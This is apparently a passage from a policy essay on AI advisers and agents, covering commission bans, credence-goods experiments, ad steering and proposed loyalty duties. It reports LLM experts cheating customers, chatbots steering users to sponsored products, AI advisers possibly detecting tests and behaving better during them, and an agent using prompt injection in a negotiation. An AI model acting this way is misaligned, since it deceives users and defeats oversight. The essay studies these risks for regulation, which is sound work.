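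### Where information ends and advice begins

Regulators have traditionally distinguished advice to a particular person from information addressed to the public. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court let a man keep publishing investment newsletters after the SEC had revoked his firm's registration as an adviser, because the newsletters did not respond to any particular reader's situation. European and British law similarly treat a personal recommendation as the core of regulated investment advice. A web page explaining annuities is information, but telling a customer "Given your age and your mortgage, move the money into this one" is advice, at least if an authorised firm says it.

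A chatbot can cross that line in the middle of a conversation. The woman asks what an annuity is, then mentions that she is 60, then asks whether she should buy one. No human at the company decides when the service became advice. Someone who asks the same assistant about her savings every week receives more regular and more individual advice than most people get from a broker, so an assistant might meet those two of the five ERISA conditions more easily than the man who saw the woman once. But its maker can write in the terms of service that nobody should base a decision on its answers, and then argue that there was never the mutual understanding the test requires.

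Regulators have mostly responded to AI by applying existing rules to firms they already supervise. FINRA, the American brokerage industry's own regulator, holds that its rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. In 2023 the SEC proposed a more specific rule that would have required firms to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in software that guides investors, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Also in 2025, the European securities regulator, ESMA, warned the public that openly available AI tools are not covered by the supervision that protects clients of authorised advisers.

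Since April 2026, Britain has let authorised firms offer "targeted support", suggesting a course of action that suits a group of customers with similar circumstances without fully assessing each one. This could bring cheap help to people who would never pay for an adviser, and an AI system could deliver it easily. But it also lets a firm rely on a few facts about a customer when its chatbot may have many more. If a customer has just told the chatbot that she is ill, a suggestion designed for healthy 60-year-olds is hard to defend, even if the rules for the group permit it.

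### When the expert diagnoses and sells

A mechanic who tells a driver that he needs a new gearbox and then fits one both advises and sells, and the driver often can't tell afterwards whether he needed it. Economists call such services credence goods because customers have to take them on trust. Financial advice is also a credence good. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, set up a credence goods market with AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

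In each market four experts competed for four customers. A customer had either a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and only the expert could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and fixed small problems. An expensive one cost 6 and fixed both. A cure was worth 10 to the customer, and staying away from the market was worth 1.6. With no rules, an expert could give everyone the cheap treatment and charge the expensive price *p*. A customer who expected that would reckon on

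0.5 × 10 − *p* = 5 − *p*

and would stay away unless *p* was 3 or less. Experts with no instructions about whose interests to serve asked about 8 and planned to cheat in exactly this way. No customers came, and the market collapsed.

A rule that experts must charge for the treatment they actually give made the market look better than it was. The same experts now asked about 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, earning 2 on the first and only 1 on the second. A customer who worked this out would have expected the cheap treatment every time. That was worth 5 − 4 = 1 to her on average, so she would have stayed out of the market and kept her 1.6. All the AI customers entered. They checked whether prices were low but ignored the expert's incentive to give the cheap treatment, which is the mistake a client makes when she checks an adviser's fee but not his commission.

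Making experts liable for a cure ended the under-treatment, and every customer took part. But experts charged about 8 whatever the problem was, which left the customer with 2, while economic theory predicted that competition would leave her with 5. A one-sentence instruction to maximise the combined earnings of both sides had a broader effect on honesty than liability did. Experts who received it almost never cheated, though they set their prices so low that they lost money.

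When the game ran for 16 rounds, customers returned to the unregulated market once prices fell, but most of the cheating continued. When customers could recognise individual experts, the experts were slightly more honest if they had no set goal. If the experts were told to maximise their own earnings, customers did worse than if they had all stayed away, because they kept returning to experts who had cheated them.

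The agents knew they were in an experiment, played as "Player A" and "Player B", and had no professional or legal standards to meet apart from the rule in force. A model that cheats in such a game may behave differently with a real client, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. The finding on liability also applies poorly to pensions, because their outcomes arrive too late to test the advice and the law has to judge it when the adviser gives it. The strong effect of one sentence is more useful to a regulator. It suggests that the goal a company chooses can decide whether its AI adviser is honest, so inspectors could check what that goal is. It doesn't settle whether the law should prescribe the goal as a duty of loyalty.

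### Ten thousand invented clients

Human mystery shopping is slow, and shoppers visit each adviser only once or twice. So the Boston visits could describe advisers in general but could hardly prove that a particular one was biased. An inspector can test an AI adviser with as many invented clients as they want, using the same system that real customers use.

Suppose an inspector sends identical groups of invented clients to two copies of an AI adviser, only one of which earns a commission on the 1 percent product. If about half the clients in each group receive the recommendation, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is roughly

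1.96 × √(0.5 / *n*)

where *n* is the number of clients in each group. With 150 in each, about what the Boston study could have managed, the margin is 11 percentage points. With 10,000 in each, it is 1.4 points. A bias of 5 points would be invisible in the smaller test and obvious in the larger one. If a million people use the adviser, it would mean 50,000 bad recommendations.

The inspector can also change one fact about the client at a time and see how the advice changes. The client might be 75 instead of 60, speak poor English, or say that a competitor's product looks cheaper. The inspector can also check whether the system asks about losses more gently when it has a risky fund to sell. This testing catches sincere mistakes as well as bias, because the inspector doesn't need to know why the system recommends too many technology shares to everyone. But she does need a standard of good advice,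 and experts disagree more about what that standard should be than about whether a commission should change the answer.

Invented clients are an imperfect test because they tend to be clear and consistent, while real people forget to mention a second mortgage or change their minds. A system might also detect the test and give better advice during it, much as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and lowered emissions while they ran. Inspectors can make this harder by basing the clients on real conversations and comparing the test results with the advice the company's actual customers received.

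These tests also need the company's cooperation because, although anyone can pose as a client, only the company can supply a copy of its system with the commission switched off. Companies replace their models several times a year, so an AI adviser that passes may need testing again a few months later.

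## Does banning commissions work better than supervising advice?

Inspectors who test advice for bias have to keep testing, because advisers still earn more from some products than from others. A commission ban removes the payments that create this difference.

Suppose the woman with $200,000 of retirement savings asks a broker to choose between two similar funds. One charges 0.2 percent a year and pays him $1,000 if she buys it. The other charges 1 percent and pays him $7,000. Over 20 years the expensive fund would cost her about $27,000 more in today's money. If the broker cares only about money, and has to repay her loss whenever somebody catches him, he will still recommend the expensive fund as long as

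chance that somebody catches him × $27,000 < $6,000

which is true for any chance below 22 percent. Few clients would ever notice the problem, and no regulator reads a fifth of all recommendations. If the chance is 2 percent, only a penalty above $300,000 will deter him. A ban reduces the $6,000 to nothing, so even weak supervision is enough to keep him from preferring the expensive fund.

Bias comes from the difference in what an adviser earns on each product, whatever form the payment takes, according to the economics consultancy Oxera's *How to pay for advice and distribution in financial services?* (2018). A bank that earns a higher margin on its own fund has the same reason to push it as a broker has to push a fund that pays him a higher commission. Equal payments would remove only part of the problem. If both funds paid the broker $4,000, he wouldn't care which one his client bought,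 but he would still lose $4,000 by telling her to leave her money where it was.

### Who has banned what

British advisers used to be paid mainly by commission from the companies whose products they recommended. The companies recovered the money through yearly charges, so many customers believed that the advice was free, as the FCA's *Financial Advice Market Review* (2016) describes. A reform called the Retail Distribution Review ended these commissions for investment advice at the start of 2013, and clients have since had to agree a fee with their adviser. The reform also raised the qualifications advisers need and required them to say whether they choose from the whole market or only part of it.

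The Netherlands has banned commissions on retail investments since 2014, according to the investor group BETTER FINANCE's *Evidence & Arguments for Banning Inducements in Retail Investment Services* (2022). The ban also applies when people buy without advice. Australia banned most commissions on new investment advice in 2013 but let advisers keep collecting older ones until the end of 2020. It still allows capped commissions on life insurance.

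The European Union has not fully banned commissions. Since 2018, it has barred advisers who call themselves independent from keeping them, but other advisers still can. In 2023 the European Commission proposed a ban for sales without advice, but the member states' governments removed it from their version of the plan in 2024 (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Retail investment package*). The final deal, the Retail Investment Strategy, came in December 2025. It tightens the conditions for commissions and leaves each country free to ban them, according to the trade site Alchempro. National ambassadors approved the text on 5 June 2026, but Parliament still had to confirm it (Roux (2026), *EU retail investment deal approved by national ambassadors*). The law firm Linklaters expects most of the rules to apply from about the second quarter of 2029.

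### What the British ban changed

The first official assessment, the FCA's *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014), relied on the consultancy Europe Economics, which found that sales shifted abruptly around the date of the ban. Sales fell for products that had paid high commissions and rose for those that had paid little or nothing. Online investment platforms were growing at the time and influenced what people bought, but the consultants thought this could not fully explain such sudden shifts. Britain had no comparable group of advisers outside the ban, so this is weaker evidence than the American comparison between states with and without a fiduciary duty, but it is what we would expect if commissions had been driving the recommendations.

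The effect on costs is less clear. Product prices fell by at least the amount of the old commissions. One investment platform calculated that the average yearly fee on its 100 most popular funds had dropped by 22 percent, to 1.03 percent (Funds Europe, *Investors reap the rewards of RDR*, 2016). But part of the old fee had paid for advice, which customers now had to buy separately. The price of advice seems to have risen for at least some of them, and Europe Economics could not tell whether customers' total costs had gone up or down.

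The FCA's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020) found that advisers charged an average of 2.4 percent of the money invested for initial advice and 0.8 percent a year after that. Including the charges on the investments themselves, customers paid a total of 1.9 percent a year. Someone with £150,000, roughly the average for an advised customer, would pay £3,600 at the start and £2,850 a year. More than 80 percent of ongoing services charged one of three round rates, and those charging 1 percent were not noticeably different from those charging 0.5 percent. Many customers didn't know what they were paying. The ban on commissions had made advisers less biased between products, but it hadn't made customers better at shopping for an adviser.

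Banning commissions also left advisers with a reason to recommend that clients act, because most firms chose to charge only if the client went ahead. This matters most for people thinking of giving up a workplace pension that guarantees them an income for life. When the FCA checked advice on such transfers in 2018, only 60 percent of it was clearly suitable and 17 percent appeared unsuitable. The FCA had targeted its checks, so these figures don't describe the whole market. In October 2020 it banned firms from charging only when a transfer goes ahead in most of these cases.

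### The advice gap

The main objection to commission bans is that they leave less wealthy people without advice. The number of British advisers fell around the time of the reform, mostly because banks closed their advice services. Banks had been more willing than small firms to serve people with little money. Bad publicity and compensation payments after earlier scandals also drove the banks out. Among the remaining firms, the share requiring new clients to have more than £100,000 to invest rose from about 13 percent in 2013 to 32 percent in 2015, according to a survey the FCA cites.

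Advisers told the FCA that taking on a new client costs about £1,000, mostly to find out about the client's circumstances. At the average rate of 2.4 percent, the initial fee covers that only if the client invests at least about £42,000. A client with £10,000 would bring in £240, and most people without an adviser said they would want to pay less than 1 percent, which is £100 on that sum. Commissions hid the price of advice from clients but did not reduce the cost of providing it.

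People who refuse to pay once they see the price may be right. The FCA took this view in 2014 of many people with small sums to invest. But hidden charges may also have led some people to invest savings they would otherwise have left in the bank. In an FCA illustration, £10,000 kept in cash from 2008 to 2018 grew to £11,720, while the same sum invested grew to £21,905. Even if a biased adviser had chosen a fund that cost two percentage points more each year, the investor would have ended up with about £18,200. Returns have been lower in other decades, but biased advice can still be better than none for somebody who would never invest without being persuaded.

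It is uncertain how many such people the ban affected. The German consumer federation vzbv's *Impact of the Comission Ban in the United Kingdom* (2017) argued that the gap was already closing, partly because clients could now pay their adviser in monthly instalments. The share of British adults who had received advice in the past year rose from 6 percent in 2017 to 8 percent in 2020, but both figures come from after the ban, so they don't show how many people had advice before it. In 2020 about 8.4 million people with at least £10,000 to save or invest had received no formal help with the decision. Most people who had not sought advice said they didn't think they needed it, and a commission or a lower fee might not have changed their minds.

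Australia's experience is even harder to interpret. Adviser numbers fell from about 28,000 in 2018 to about 16,000 five years later, but the government had also introduced an exam and stricter education rules, and the big banks had left the business. Oxera (2015), which compared several countries, doubted that blanket controls would work, because each market had its own problems.

Britain's reply to the objection is targeted support, a new service that lets firms make suggestions to groups of similar customers. A pension company could tell everyone of a certain age who is saving too little that people like them should consider paying in more, without the £1,000 of individual fact-finding. The FCA estimates that 23 million people get too little help from the current market (*Supporting consumers' pensions and investment decisions*, 2025). At least 18 million may use targeted support within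 a decade (Baxter, *FCA's targeted support rules effective from April 2026*, 2025). Only 13 firms applied to offer it in the first months (Professional Adviser, *FCA reveals 13 firms applied for targeted support authorisation*). The FCA plans to review the scheme within two years (the law firm CMS, *Targeted support*).

Targeted support makes help cheaper without bringing commissions back, but the firms best placed to offer it are banks and pension companies that sell their own products. If they pay for the service out of the margins on those products, customers will again get seemingly free help from a firm that gains when they buy.

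### How a company can pay an AI assistant to steer

AI assistants already give hundreds of millions of people help that costs them nothing. A seller's money can influence that help in several ways:

- Advertising: the seller pays for a message shown beside or inside the answer.
- Referral fees: the assistant's owner earns a share of each purchase that starts in the conversation.
- Ranking: the seller pays to come first when the assistant lists several options.
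- Own products: the assistant's owner sells something itself and earns more when the assistant recommends it.

ChatGPT is the largest assistant with advertising. OpenAI introduced ads there in February 2026, and by October more than 100,000 advertisers had used them; the service has over 1.2 billion weekly users (OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). The ads began as text in a section marked "sponsored" below the chat, and OpenAI has announced ads with pictures. According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI is sticking more ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company says advertisers don't influence the answers, and Plus and Pro subscribers see no ads. Microsoft has put ads in Copilot and its predecessor since 2023, and Google began testing them in its search engine's AI Mode in 2025. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads.

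People act on what assistants recommend. In a July 2026 survey of 2,338 American adults, 57.5 percent of those who used AI at least occasionally had bought something because a chatbot recommended it, and the same share had decided against buying something. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026), which cites the survey, warns that such answers don't show how often a conversation leads to a purchase. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) tracked people's actual browsing and found that assistants can move users towards brands they had shown no earlier interest in.

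### Do people notice?

Wu and colleagues gave 23 AI models a mild instruction to favour sponsored flights, and most recommended one that cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiment with twelve models and got similar results. It also found that asking for the options in a table, a request of about 30 tokens (words or parts of words), was enough to stop the steering. But a traveller has to suspect something before she thinks of asking, and a company could train its assistant to favour the sponsor in tables too.

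In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, only 22.3 percent of people noticed any bias after talking to a chatbot told to promote certain books. Those who noticed could usually name the promoted books, so the difficulty was becoming suspicious in the first place. When the chatbot had to hide its purpose, only 14.6 percent noticed. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share of people who preferred their book to a dollar fell by about five percentage points. It fell just as much among people who had seen "Sponsored" labels from the start, which suggests that the labels hadn't made them think about what the chatbot was doing.

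In one version of the experiment, the chatbot listed the promoted books first but described them neutrally, and 26.8 percent of people chose one, compared with 61.2 percent when it argued for them. Most of the chatbot's influence therefore came from what it said about the books rather than where it placed them.

### Label the advertising, separate it or ban it

Labels are the simplest remedy, but they barely worked in the e-book experiment. Separating advertising from answers looks more promising, since it leaves sellers a place on the screen and stops them from using the conversation to persuade people. OpenAI says its own ads work this way. However, separation is hard to verify from outside. The assistant's owner still earns more when people shop, so it may gradually train a model that steers conversations towards shopping, even if no advertiser influences an answer. A question about holiday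 weather might get an honest answer followed by an offer to compare hotels, with hotel ads underneath. Someone would have to test the assistant regularly to find such habits, and a ban is meant to reduce the need for that supervision.

A ban on payments from sellers is easier to enforce than supervision of advice, because an inspector can find a referral fee in a company's accounts without understanding the model. However, a ban doesn't stop an assistant from recommending its owner's products, since no outside seller pays for that. Banning only outside payments would therefore give large companies with many products of their own an advantage over independent assistants. The British ban also doesn't cover sales without advice, and an owner could argue that its assistant merely shows people what is available. The Dutch approach would close that gap by covering those sales too.

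Lawmakers could also allow payments but require them to be the same whichever product the user buys. Suppose an assistant earns 2 percent of the price of each flight its user books. It gets $6 from a $300 ticket and $12 from a $600 one, so it gains by recommending the expensive ticket even though every airline pays the same rate. A fixed fee of $5 per booking on any airline would remove that incentive. The assistant would still have a small incentive to encourage travel, but most people who ask about flights have already decided to go.

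For everyday shopping, keeping advertising separate from advice and using fixed fees is probably enough, because a customer soon finds out if her headphones are bad and can go elsewhere next time. Pensions, loans and insurance need a ban on commissions, because mistakes there cost far more and take far longer to notice. The ban would also need to cover products sold by the assistant's owner, at least by forbidding the assistant to recommend them over cheaper equivalents.

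### Who would pay for a free assistant?

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) defends advertising as one of the things that keep ChatGPT free for more than a billion people. This is the same argument as the advice-gap objection. If sellers were banned from paying AI companies, the companies might limit or close the free service, and the people who lost it would be those who could least afford a subscription.

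In the summer of 2026, ChatGPT's advertising was bringing in $1 billion a year, or only about one dollar for each weekly user. If an assistant steered a user to a flight that cost $300 too much, she would lose about 300 times what the ads earned from her in a year. But advertising is growing fast. The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to over 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*, so a ban will cost more in lost revenue the longer lawmakers wait.

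A ban limited to financial products would not affect most of this income. It would also harm people with small savings less than the British ban did, because an AI system can ask a client about her circumstances for far less than the £1,000 a human adviser spends. Subscriptions, business customers and advertising for other goods could cover that cost. If they didn't, the state could pay, as Britain already does for Pension Wise, a free service that explains pension choices to people over 50 without selling them anything.

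## Should an AI agent owe its user a duty of loyalty?

A ban on commissions removes one reason for an AI agent to work against its user. The agent's owner could still profit by steering her to its own products, selling what it learns about her or keeping her inside its app. A duty of loyalty would cover all of these because it puts the user's interests first, and courts could apply that principle to tricks nobody has thought of yet. American annuity buyers get slightly better returns where brokers owe such a duty. But clients can sue a broker, while software has no money and no legal standing, so lawmakers also have to decide who owes the duty when the agent is an AI.

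### Doctors, lawyers and data companies

Patients confide in doctors and cannot easily check what the doctors do with the information. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in the 2010s that people depend on companies like Google and Facebook in much the same way, and called such companies "information fiduciaries". He and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard proposed that these companies should keep personal data secure, act in users' best interests and never use what they know to abuse users' trust, as Goodman explains in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026). Congress never adopted the idea.

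Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen of Columbia University objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company with a duty of loyalty to its users would have conflicting obligations, because the directors of a typical American technology company owe their loyalty to its shareholders. Facebook made nearly all its money by holding users' attention and selling it to advertisers, so putting users first would have meant giving up much of its income. A doctor may sometimes gain from an unnecessary test, but her income doesn't depend on constantly acting against her patients' interests.

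Balkin replied that directors serve shareholders only within the law. If a statute forbids a company to betray its users, its directors needn't do so for profit, any more than they need to dump waste in a river. That answers the legal point, but a company that loses money by being loyal will still read the duty as narrowly as it can. The objection therefore matters more for AI companies that sell advertising or run a shop, which are in the position Khan and Pozen described, than for those that live on subscriptions. Subscription companies mostly gain when their users are satisfied, although users can only complain about what they notice.

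### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, published a draft law on AI agents on 29 June 2026 and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July. The June text of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) covers software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on her behalf. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million American customers in any month of the past year. The platform can be a shop, a social network, a bank or an AI service, so a popular AI assistant could be both an agent for its own users and a platform that has to admit other companies' agents.

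The bill doesn't seem to cover a chatbot that only gives advice, or a sales chatbot that acts for a shop. It might not help the woman with $200,000 of retirement savings either. If she authorises an agent to move the money between two pension companies with a few million customers each, neither company would count as a large platform. The duties might still apply if she also lets the same agent shop on Amazon, because the duties refer to a user's financial accounts without saying where those accounts must be held.

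An agent that the bill does cover would have these main duties:

- Loyalty: it may not act in a way that benefits itself at the user's expense, causes her foreseeable harm, or goes against her directions or reasonable expectations.
- Care: it must show the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person.
- Confidentiality: it may use her data only for the task she gave it, and never for advertising, profiling or sale.
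- Records: it must log what it does for her as it does it, and show her the log if she asks.
- Delegation: it may not pass her authority to another company's system unless she specifically agrees and that system has the same duties.

The loyalty duty forbids acts that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". The bill defines a custodial user agent as the software itself, but a commission benefits the company that owns the software. A court would probably read the words to include the owner, but the wording could easily make this explicit. An act breaches the duty only if it both benefits the agent and harms the user, so an agent's owner may earn a commission if the user is no worse off. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* allows affiliate links, which pay the agent's owner when a user buys through them, as long as the agent doesn't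 put its own interests above the user's.

The bill is stricter about consent than ordinary fiduciary law, which usually lets an informed client agree to a conflict of interest. Under the bill, no agreement can weaken the duties, even if the user signs a contract or clicks "I agree". This makes sense because people almost never read what they are agreeing to.

### The register, the certifiers and the right to bring an agent

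An agent's provider would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use a platform's interface. The FTC could let providers vouch for themselves, and would then have up to 180 days to evaluate them. By then, users may have moved on to a newer model.

The FTC could also recognise independent bodies to certify agents. It would presume that a certified agent complies with the duties until somebody showed otherwise. No single AI company or platform would be allowed to own a certifier or supply most of its income. But a certifier could still get all its income from AI companies, with ten companies each supplying a tenth, and it would lose those customers if it refused to certify their agents.

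A loyal agent can't help its user on a platform that blocks it. The bill would therefore give people a right to use an agent of their choice on any large platform, on the same terms that apply when they use the platform themselves. A platform with its own agent would have to give competing agents equivalent access. It could set security standards and charge proportionate fees for heavy use. If it refused an agent access on security grounds, it would have to report the refusal to the FTC, and the agent's provider could appeal. Goodman compares this with a 1968 decision that required America's telephone monopolies to let customers attach other companies' devices to the network.

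According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), agents would enter through a separate "door" instead of posing as their users. This would make it easier to block a malicious agent. It would also let a shop see which customers have agents, and the June text does not forbid the shop from offering worse terms to customers without them.

Only the FTC could enforce the duties, although users could complain to it. The company behind an agent must take reasonable measures to make it comply, and is responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations. If an agent is disloyal to a user only once but seriously harms her, the company may be able to argue that its measures were reasonable and that a single violation is not a pattern.

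The U.S. Senate's record lists Warner as the bill's only sponsor and its referral to the Commerce Committee as the latest action. The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### What the bill leaves open

Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, doubts that the technology is ready. A log can show which hotel an agent booked, but she points out that nobody can yet get a reliable account of why the agent chose it. When several agents deal with each other, it may be impossible to tell which one caused a bad result.

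The agent also has to know the user's interests. A shopper may want something cheap, well made, ethical and likely to impress the neighbours, and she may not know how she ranks these. Goodman warns that if the agent misjudges her interests, it may be hard to tell whether it made an honest mistake or favoured its owner.

As with biased advice, it is easier to tell honest mistakes from disloyalty across thousands of cases than in one. An agent that makes honest mistakes should wrongly pick its owner's partner hotels about as often as similar hotels that pay the owner nothing. An agent that favours the partners may still be doing so innocently, because it may know more about hotels that share data with its owner, but users are worse off either way. A duty of loyalty could therefore depend on results instead of motives.

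Goodman also worries that a President who controls the FTC could use a register to favour some AI companies and punish others, since the register determines which agents may do business on the largest platforms. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the President's power to dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies such as the FTC.

The bill also has no rule on who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets one that costs far more than she expected. Older law helps a little. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* cites the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, enacted by 52 American states and territories, which makes contracts formed by software valid. Suppose a user and a shop have agreed that her agent may spend no more than $300.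 If the shop fails to apply that limit and the agent spends $500, she may be able to reverse the purchase. The user who asked for a good hotel had not agreed on a limit with anyone, so she would probably have to pay.

### Who should owe the duty?

Warner's bill puts most of the duties on the software and makes the company responsible for supervising it. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues that a duty on software would be unenforceable. It proposes imposing fiduciary duties on both the developer that trains the underlying model and the deployer that offers the agent to users. According to the brief, ordinary agency law probably won't impose these duties by itself, because it requires the user to have direct control over whoever acts for her.

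Under their proposal, both companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, and neither could let it seriously harm users by steering them towards affiliated products. They could use a user's data only to carry out her instructions, unless she gave informed consent to another use. The agent would also need her approval before taking certain high-stakes actions, such as some in finance. The consent rule for data is weaker than Warner's, which users cannot waive, but the approval rule is stronger and would require the agent to get approval from the woman with the $200,000 before moving her savings.

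The brief also offers an answer to Khan and Pozen. A company would be a fiduciary only while an agent under its control acts on a user's behalf, and only for the task she gave it. ERISA, the workplace pensions law, limits its duties in the same way. Genasci Smith and colleagues would begin with health care and finance, where companies already serve shareholders while owing duties to patients or clients. That would reduce the conflict between shareholders' and users' interests, though the evidence on bank and brokerage advice suggests that financial companies have not managed it very well.

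Making developers fiduciaries could leave them owing loyalty to both sides of a deal. In Anthropic's office market, Claude models bargained on both sides of every deal, so Anthropic would have owed loyalty to both the buyer and the seller. A law firm generally may not represent both sides of a negotiation, but barring a developer from every deal in which both people use its model would make little sense, since a few developers supply most of the market. It would work better to give the developer a narrower duty to keep each user's secrets from the other side's agent and to train its models to favour neither side, while the deployer would owe full loyalty to its own customer.

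Consumer Reports, an American non-profit best known for testing products, would put the duty on whoever operates the agent. If an agent logs in with its user's password, it may be unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong. If an organisation runs the agent under its own identity, that organisation can be the user's legal agent and may owe her a duty to act competently. Consumer Reports also works with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* project, which aims to make agents "loyal by design".

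### What AI companies promise

Loyal Agents' *Observable Contractual Loyalty* (April 2026) found that none of the consumer terms it surveyed from leading AI developers included an express duty of loyalty. Loyal Agents also publishes scenarios for testing whether an agent keeps a promise of loyalty. An express promise would matter even without a new statute, because the FTC can already act against a company that deceives customers about what it sells.

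Developers say more about loyalty in the documents that describe how their models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Under it, models should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets, and should usually treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value. But a shop's chatbot receives instructions from both the shop and the customer. Earlier versions of the Model Spec put the deploying business's instructions ahead of the user's when they conflicted.

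Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also generally gives businesses more trust than users. A business may restrict what Claude does for users, but it may not turn Claude against their basic interests. Claude should always be willing to tell a user what it cannot help with, even if it can't say why, so she can look elsewhere. These are minimum protections and fall well short of loyalty, which would put the user first. She also cannot enforce them as she could a legal duty, and Anthropic can rewrite them at any time.

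### When the user wants something harmful

Suppose a man tells his agent to put $2,000 into an online casino. Under Warner's draft, the agent may not manage his accounts in a way that causes foreseeable harm or goes against his directions. On a literal reading, the safest course is to do nothing, because an agent that never touches the account breaks neither rule. The man cannot waive the rule on harm, so a cautious company might make its agents refuse gambling, payday loans and risky shares, even though he could lawfully choose any of these himself.

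Rules for lawyers leave more to the client. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, a lawyer should explain the risks of a settlement, but the client decides whether to accept it. Anthropic's constitution similarly leans towards a person's freedom to choose when a legal activity endangers only that person. A loyalty duty could likewise cover only harms the user has not knowingly chosen. The agent would tell the man what he can expect to lose and then carry out his instruction.

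A duty of loyalty is harder to apply when a user's instructions conflict. For example, a man tells his agent in January to block all casinos, then tells it at two o'clock one morning in March to lift the block. Always obeying the latest instruction would make the block pointless, but never lifting it would take away his control over his own money. A reasonable compromise is for the agent to hold any casino payment until the next afternoon and send it if he still wants it to.

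### When somebody else pays for the agent

Suppose an airline cancels a flight and a passenger asks its chatbot what she can claim. The airline would prefer to give her a voucher, but she may be entitled to cash. Neither Warner's bill nor the Stanford proposal would make anyone her fiduciary, because she didn't appoint the chatbot to act for her. Such a duty would be strange here, since the airline would be paying for an advocate against itself.

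A company lawyer faces a similar problem when interviewing an employee about an accident, because the employee may assume the lawyer is on his side. If the company's interests conflict with the employee's, the model rules require the lawyer to explain that he represents the company. In that case, they also forbid him to give an employee who has no lawyer any legal advice except to get one.

For AI, the ban on advice would probably protect people better than the explanation, because warning labels did little to make chatbots less persuasive in experiments. Under the ban, an airline's chatbot could tell a passenger what the law entitles her to and take down her claim, but it could not advise her to accept the voucher. The same rule would suit an assistant provided by an employer. If an employee asks it whether to accept a redundancy offer, it should say that it cannot advise her, instead of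 making a friendly case for signing.

A shop's assistant is harder to classify when it also buys things for the customer. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping uses a customer's shopping history to recommend products and purchases, and Genasci Smith and colleagues report that Amazon does not tell customers how it weighs its own products against alternatives. If a customer authorises the assistant to buy for her, Warner's bill would require it to serve her interests and not Amazon's. But a company could try to escape the duty by having the assistant recommend a product and letting the customer place the order. In a study by Salvi and colleagues, e-book shoppers made the final choice themselves, and the chatbot still steered most of them. A duty of loyalty should therefore also apply when a shopping assistant presents its recommendation as the best choice for the customer.

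### How far may a loyal agent go?

An agent can also be too loyal to its user, at other people's expense. Anthropic has asked law firms how an agent can argue for its client without treating the other side unfairly, according to *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish account of a *Financial Times* report. The company is also working on norms for bargaining between models, 凤凰网 reports. It is considering how often an agent should check with its user, and how to make an agent wary of its opponent without making it paranoid. Anthropic declined to comment.

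Lawyers have well-developed rules on how honest they must be with the other side when bargaining for a client. Suppose a woman is selling a bike and would take $40. Under the model rules, her lawyer generally needn't volunteer facts that help the buyer, much as Organ could keep quiet about the peace treaty in 1815. He may not falsely tell the buyer that somebody else has offered $60, which would be a false statement of material fact. But he may say that she won't go below $60, because the official commentary treats statements about what a client would accept as an ordinary part of bargaining that people don't take literally.

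Whether an AI agent should bluff like this is open to dispute. An agent that never bluffs may get its user a worse deal against one that does. But people may take a machine's statement about its negotiating limits more literally than a lawyer's. Anthropic's constitution holds Claude to a stricter standard than the lawyers' rules. It tells Claude to basically never lie, even in small ways, and to be honest with the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests.

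An honest agent can still keep secret the lowest price its user would accept, but only if it declines to answer questions about that price whether the true answer is yes or no. Suppose the buyer asks, "Would she take $50?" If the agent says no whenever that is true and declines to answer only when the answer is yes, the buyer can infer from a refusal that she would take $50.

The lawyers' rules restrict the methods a negotiator may use but don't require a fair result. That seems right for agents too. A lawyer who accepted a worse deal out of kindness to the other parties, as some agents did in Anthropic's book swap, would be disloyal unless the client had agreed. An agent also has no good way to know what result would be fair, because it has heard only one side's needs in full. Restrictions on methods are easier to check, since an inspector can find a made-up rival offer by comparing the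 transcript with the agent's records.

AI agents need at least one restriction that lawyers never did, a ban on prompt injection of the kind Inject+Voss used in the negotiation tournament. A lawyer could not trick the other side's assistant into handing over a confidential file, and a loyal agent should not be able to do the equivalent. Warner's draft does little about this because its duties are owed only to the user. A platform could shut out an agent that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity", so an agent that cheated once could stay. The bill would also set up a working group to propose ways to prevent agents from harming businesses and the government, but it doesn't mention harm to people on the other side of a deal.

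凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has also explored having users sign a document that sets out an agent's task and the rules it must follow. The document would help settle later disputes about what the user authorised. It could not authorise the agent to invent a rival offer, just as a client's signature does not allow a lawyer to lie. But an agent that follows all these rules can still get a much better price than an equally honest agent running on a weaker model.

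## Can independent advice, or an AI of one's own, even up the two sides?

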